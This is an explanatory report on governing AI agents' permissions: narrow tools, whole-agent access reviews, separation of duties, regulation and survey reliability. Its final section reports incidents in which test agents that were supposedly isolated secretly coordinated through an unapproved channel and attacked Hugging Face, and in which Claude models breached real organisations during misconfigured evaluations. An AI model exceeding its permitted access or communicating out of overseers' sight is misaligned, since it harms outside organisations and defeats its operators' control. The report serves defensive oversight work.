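An operator may not need an exact total if the agent has only a few narrow tools. The invoice assistant could have just two. One would look up an invoice by number, through an account that can open nothing else, and the other would create a ticket with a reason from a fixed list. The assistant would have no shell, no browser and no way to call the reporting agent. An administrator could then list its possible effects on one page. The fixed list of reasons also prevents the assistant from asking anyone to change bank details.

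Pérez-Acle gives this approach a theoretical basis. A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly, as long as it has a checkable set that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can reject any program outside the set without proving anything about it. An arbitrary script is outside the set, so the company can refuse it even if it happens to be harmless.

The narrow tools still have to enforce what their descriptions promise. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition:

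effects the controls allow, in the policy's terms ⊆ effects the policy permits

In their example, a policy permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential contains only the permission "send mail". The mail service correctly accepts the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob, so the condition fails. A program can check the condition if the policy and the effect descriptions use a suitably limited language, the translation into the policy's terms never leaves out an effect, and confinement blocks every route around the checks. These requirements are demanding, but a team could plausibly meet them for two tools.

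Confinement always excludes some acceptable work. The confined assistant, for example, couldn't compare a bill with the supplier's contract or convert an invoice from an unusual format. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that admits only compliant programs must exclude some compliant ones, including one about as long as the rulebook itself. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone would need the excluded programs.

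There is little evidence on how much usefulness agents lose when narrower tools replace a shell or browser, and no study seems to have measured this directly. Agents in Muruaga's benchmark tests completed fewer tasks under limits on combinations of actions, but they kept their tools.

The loss from forbidding a plan should be smaller when the agent can do the same job another way. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that sends a larger set to an outside analysis service. If both produce an adequate report, the user loses nothing when the second is forbidden. They suggest letting an agent first explore with limited access, then look for a plan within its existing permissions, and request more permissions only if it finds none.

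A short list of narrow tools is probably too restrictive for a coding agent, which has to run the programs it writes. The operator can instead confine its shell to a sandbox with a copy of the code and no company credentials. This limits what the agent can do while it works, but the finished program may later run on a company server with much wider access. The company then has to review that program or confine it too.

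## How organisations review agent permissions, and how much they see

An agent with a few narrow tools stays that way only if somebody notices when a colleague connects another account or widens a scope. Many organisations hold access reviews, in which the person responsible for a system confirms that each user still needs each permission. These reviews work badly for agents, because each reviewer can reasonably approve a permission that is dangerous only in combination with others. In the invoice example, the file store's reviewer would approve Mara's access to payroll because she needs it for her job.

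### Reviewing the whole agent

A review of the whole agent starts with everything the agent can bring about, across all systems, and compares that with the agent's purpose:

excess authority = effective authority \ effects the purpose requires

For the invoice assistant, the record of such a review might look like this:

| Part of the review | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
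| Purpose | Answer employees' questions about suppliers' bills and prepare the annual supplier report |
| Reviewer | One security analyst who can read the permissions in every system involved |
| Effective authority | Read the mailbox, invoices and payroll; create tickets; get web pages published |
| Excess | Payroll; publishing outside the weeks of the annual report |
| Unknown | What colleagues may do in response to a ticket |
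| Next review | After any listed event, or in six months |
| Withdrawal | Last tested on 1 September; all access ended within four minutes |

The purpose has to be specific enough to rule out some access. "Help the finance department work faster" would justify payroll access as easily as invoice access.

Mara built the assistant, but she would be a poor choice as its only owner because she might change jobs. Delinea, which sells identity-security software, surveyed finance leaders for its *Application Access Governance Report* (2026), and a sizable share reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio would make the business leader who approved the agent responsible for what it does, and the head of security responsible for its limits and for how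 quickly someone can stop it. This division makes sense because an analyst can find the payroll route but may not know about the annual report.

The reviewer needs to see permissions in every system but doesn't need to open the data. System owners can still explain their own rules, as long as one person is responsible for judging the combined permissions. An agent registry supplies some of the facts that person needs, but they still have to work out what the permissions allow together. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that a registry record who owns an agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it signs in.

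### New reviews, expiry and withdrawal

A review every quarter can leave a mistake in place for three months. Some events should therefore trigger a new review immediately:

- The agent gets a new tool, account, scope or agent to call.
- More people may use or edit it.
- Its owner leaves.
- Someone stores a more sensitive kind of data where the agent can read it.
- The model changes.

The last item is easy to forget because the permissions stay the same. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that model developers announce material changes, such as fine-tuning (further training) or added capabilities, so that organisations can reconfirm the agent's credentials.

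A company with a permission graph could automate most of this. After each change, a program would repeat the search and request a review only if the agent could reach something new. A person would still need to report changes in the data or the model, which the graph may not include.

Access with an expiry date ends unless the owner renews it, so a forgotten agent eventually loses its permissions. This matters most for abandoned pilots. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey by the security company Cequence Security and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), found that organisations had paused, dropped or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Many of these agents had working credentials that nobody removed. Expiry can also stop a useful agent, so the owner needs a warning in time to renew.

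The company should test withdrawing the assistant's access before it needs to. Disabling the assistant's own identity might leave Mara's file-store connection working, while disabling Mara's account would stop her work too. The company can withdraw access at a set time, then try a harmless read through every route, including open sessions and agents further down the chain, to measure how long each one keeps working. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* notes that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the agent's session.

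In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) reports that only 29% of respondents were very confident they could quickly revoke an agent's access if it misbehaved. To limit an agent's access, 49% disable its identity and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, while 7% have no clear method. Shutting down the environment stops the agent but leaves its permissions in place for the next copy.

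### Separation of duties

Finance departments have long forbidden dangerous combinations of permissions, such as being able to both change a supplier's bank details and approve payments to that supplier. This practice, called separation of duties, is meant to prevent any one person from controlling enough of a transaction to commit fraud and hide it.

The company lists such pairs in a conflict table and checks each person's permissions against it. A strict rule prevents anyone from holding both duties. A looser rule lets a person hold both but not use both for the same payment, which suits a small team but requires the payment system to record who carried out the earlier steps. Fifty duties produce 1,225 pairs, which is manageable because finance duties change slowly and most pairs are harmless.

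An agent can get around the table without breaking any rule in it. Suppose Lena can change bank details in the purchasing system, and she can also use a payments agent that approves small bills. A check of Lena's account finds one duty, and a check of the agent's account finds the other. To find the conflict, the company has to apply the table to everything Lena can reach:

conflict = "change bank details" ∈ reach(Lena) and "approve payments" ∈ reach(Lena)

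This requires a permission graph that covers both systems. Such graphs may be rare, since only 46% of the finance leaders in Delinea's survey continuously monitor and manage the risk from access that accumulates across applications. That figure covers access in general, so the share for agents could be lower.

Agents also weaken the protection that comes from dividing work between two people, who would have to conspire or make the same mistake for a fraud or error to get through. If one agent prepares a payment and another approves it, the log shows two identities, but the same person may have instructed both. Even if two people instructed them, a malicious invoice could mislead both agents, particularly if they run on the same model. A person who checks the bank details independently should therefore approve the payment.

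Like the table of tool pairs, a conflict table can't forbid three duties together while allowing every two.

### Split ownership and tired reviewers

Someone has to have the authority to act on what a review finds, and in many organisations it's unclear who does. Baron asked who is mainly responsible for how agents sign in and get access:

| Main owner | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
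| Development or engineering | 21% |
| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access team | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% |

The security team doesn't necessarily decide whether an agent goes live, either. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, apparently drawing on the Cequence survey, reports that heads of information or technology approve 54.5% of deployments. Heads of security have that authority in 15.8% of organisations. The person who approves the invoice assistant may therefore never see the analyst's list of what it can access.

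Split ownership does the most damage when a risk comes from the way systems connect. In the invoice example, the file-store, platform and web teams each control one part of the route by which payroll could be published, so each can reasonably expect another team to fix the problem.

Reviews also become less reliable when reviewers are tired. Suppose a company has 200 agents with 15 permissions each and reviews them all every quarter. At a minute per permission, the 3,000 decisions take 50 hours. Most of the permissions are correct, so the reviewer gets used to pressing "approve". A minute is also too short to trace the account behind a connection. If the company instead reviewed only the 20 agents whose reach had grown, at half an hour each, the work would take ten hours and each decision would get more attention.

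A company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by giving a test agent with no real data a permission they should reject. If a reviewer approves it, the company has reason to trust that reviewer's other approvals less.

Asking people to approve agents' actions one by one can cause the same fatigue. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents rated human oversight of agents as essential or very important, and 69% required approval before an agent could open sensitive data. The alliance considers such approval a short-term safeguard that becomes a bottleneck. People also bypass slow approvals. A survey by Delinea (2026) found that 76% of employees had bypassed the required process for using AI.

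Organisations don't always fix the faults they find. Of the finance leaders, 26% reported access findings that recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings that had stayed open for at least three years. Each excess permission in a review record should therefore have a deadline and be removed automatically if the owner doesn't respond by then.

### What NIST, Singapore and the EU expect

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mainly asked questions. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), sought comments between 5 February and 2 April on a possible demonstration project. NIST asked how to identify agents, handle delegated authority and keep tamper-proof logs. It also asked how to set least privilege, the minimum access a task requires, for an agent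 whose actions nobody can fully predict.

One of their questions partly addresses combined permissions: if an agent gets new tools, how should an organisation judge the sensitivity of the data the agent brings together, and may the user see the combined answer? This covers what an agent could reveal, but not what it could do by combining actions.

NIST is also considering a standard called Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies in a single graph of users, objects and their attributes. A demonstration built on it could probably show an agent's access across several systems if someone translated each system's rules into the graph.

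The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November 2026. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, still calls the demonstration project "planned". The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

Bengio and colleagues' recommendations come from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. Developers should record inputs, tool calls, results and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler's team deliberately left reasoning out of its logs. The companion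 report also recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating several agents keep the records consistent, even across organisations.

Bengio and colleagues recommend granting an agent access only for its current task, instead of attaching access permanently to its identity. On approving agents for use, they describe growing agreement that risk management should focus more on an agent's capabilities, autonomy and setting than on individual tools, which supports reviewing the whole agent. But in their guidance on least privilege, identity and auditability, they don't ask anyone to calculate what an agent's permissions allow together. They call their findings exploratory, and the report has no legal force.

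Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does have legal force, but its scope is narrower. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants. An assistant that only answers questions about invoices would probably not count as high-risk, even if it accidentally had access to payroll.

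Article 12 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 12 will require records of events, so it won't cover permissions that an agent has never used.

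Therefore, none of the three requires an organisation to work out an agent's combined permissions. Microsoft goes further in its July guidance, urging customers to analyse permissions in aggregate, but this is a supplier's advice.

### What the surveys asked

The figure that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a "human sponsor" comes from a survey that the company Strata paid for. In the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announcement, however, the 28% are organisations that can reliably trace actions "to a human or system across all environments". This could include organisations that trace some actions only as far as a service account, so the share that can always find a responsible person may be below 28%. Another 46% can trace actions in some environments, 9% can't trace them at all, and 16% are unsure.

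Other surveys have produced much higher and lower figures, partly because they measured different things:

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Published wording, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata, identity software | 285 IT and security professionals, September–October 2025 | Can reliably trace actions to a human or system across all environments | 28% |
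| Baron | Aembit, identity software | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Agree that they can trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator | 69% |
| Delinea | Delinea, identity software | 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, published September 2026 | Can always trace access to sensitive data to a named human authorizer | 36% |
| Zorz | Unclear, possibly Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published 22 October 2026 | Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

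The first two surveys came from the same association only a few months apart, so the gap between 28% and 69% probably has more to do with wording than with progress. The 69% is made up of 44% who agreed "somewhat" and 25% who agreed strongly, and the 25% is close to the 28% in the earlier survey.

Words such as "all", "always" and "every" in a question also lower the share of companies that answer "yes". A company with six environments and a 90% chance of good tracing in each has only about a 53% chance of good tracing in all six, if these chances are independent. So a company that answers "no" may still be able to trace most of its agents' actions.

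The questions also concern different people. If Tom asks the assistant for a payroll file and Mara's manager approved the assistant, Tom is the initiator and the manager is the authorizer. A company might record only one of them. An auditor needs both, but no survey in the table combines them.

Delinea's survey published on 27 October 2026 is closer to the subject of combined permissions. It covered 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK, of whom 879 used AI tools or agents in critical business applications. It found that 46% monitored accumulated access and 22% had a single named owner for each application, tracked in one system. Only 11% of the organisations using AI thought their controls were keeping pace with its deployment. None of these figures measures how many organisations can calculate one agent's effective authority, and no published survey seems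 to have measured this.

### What self-reports and sponsors do to the figures

Self-reports probably overstate visibility, because people can report only the agents they know about. A security manager who has never heard of an agent on a developer's laptop will leave it out when judging how much the company sees. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a survey by Rubrik, a data-security company, of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Only 23% claimed full visibility of their agents, and the researchers thought even this was likely too high.

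Sponsors have the opposite interest, because a company that sells identity software benefits from evidence that customers lack control. Strata and Aembit both helped to write the questionnaires they paid for. This affects which questions people are asked and which results are emphasised, though it doesn't make the answers false. For example, Baron's summary states that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the full results, 68% is everyone who didn't choose "very clearly", so it includes people who can distinguish them fairly well.

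Delinea announced that 87% of IT leaders reported an AI tool or agent opening sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Help Net Security, covering the same research, wrote that they had "reported or suspected" such access, which is a weaker claim. The true share could still be higher, because organisations don't notice every incident.

These two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody can calculate a corrected figure from the published results. A larger sample wouldn't help much. If the 285 people in the Strata survey had been a random sample, the 28% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the announcements don't describe random selection, and people who answer a survey about securing agents may differ from those who ignore it.

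Comparisons within one survey are more informative, because the same people answered both questions:

| Broad claim | More specific answer | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 84% have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems (Zorz) | 51% don't report that they can audit every action | 35% |
| 94% are confident that agents have no excess access (Cequence Security) | 67% don't provision agents with least privilege | 61% |
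| 95% are confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit (Delinea) | 26% have findings that recurred in consecutive years | 21% |

The last column shows the minimum overlap between the two groups, which is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, assuming both have the same base. In the Cequence survey, for example, at least 61% of organisations were confident despite giving agents broader standing permissions. Sponsors chose which pairs of figures to publish, but the pattern recurs across several surveys with different sponsors.

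The best way to check how much organisations see is to compare their confidence with what they find when they search. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility of agents and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half reported both. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that the security company Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 responses. A company that has just searched for unknown agents and found some has better grounds for confidence than one that never looked, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict.

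Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of technical literature that excluded vendor marketing. They want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from start to finish.

An independent test would provide stronger evidence than another survey. An auditor could choose 100 agent actions at random from the logs of the systems the agents act on, then give the company a day to identify who requested each action, which agent took it and which permission allowed it. The test would measure the share of actions the company can trace, regardless of how confident its staff are.

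### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents at AI developers show how far an agent's actual access can differ from what its operator assumes. Both happened during tests of AI models, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary business agents exceed their limits.

The first involved OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

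The second involved Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access the operator assumed | Each agent worked in isolation | Presumably, the models could affect only systems set up for the tests |
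| Access that existed | Agents could communicate with one another and reach Hugging Face's systems | The models could reach real organisations' systems |
| When the operator noticed | 20 July, a week after the attack ended | By 30 July at the latest, for tests going back to April |

A permission graph might well have missed OpenAI's problem. The agents communicated through a message board that nobody had approved, so a collector working from official records would have found no link between them. The graph would have shown the 1,200 separate agents the operator expected.

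A live view would have had a better chance if it covered network traffic as well as tool calls. Tens of thousands of exchanges between agents that shouldn't communicate ought to be easy to detect. Better logs would probably have helped less. Enough evidence survived for METR to count the messages afterwards, but OpenAI didn't find the cause until after Hugging Face's disclosure. An alert based on existing records might have been enough.

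In Anthropic's case, a graph could have helped if the collector had read the test environment's actual settings, where a misconfiguration is often visible. A link from the test environment to the public internet would have been a reason to stop. A graph drawn from the intended design would not have shown that link. A live view could also have raised an alarm at the first connection to a system outside the test. Logs would have helped only if someone had compared the destinations with a list of permitted targets.

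An operator can also directly test whether an environment is isolated before starting an agent in it. From inside the environment, a tester tries to open a harmless page on an outside server the company owns, and to send a message from one supposedly isolated machine to another. If either attempt succeeds, the environment isn't isolated, even if every record lists it as isolated. If both fail, other routes may still exist, so the operator should keep monitoring the network while the agents run.
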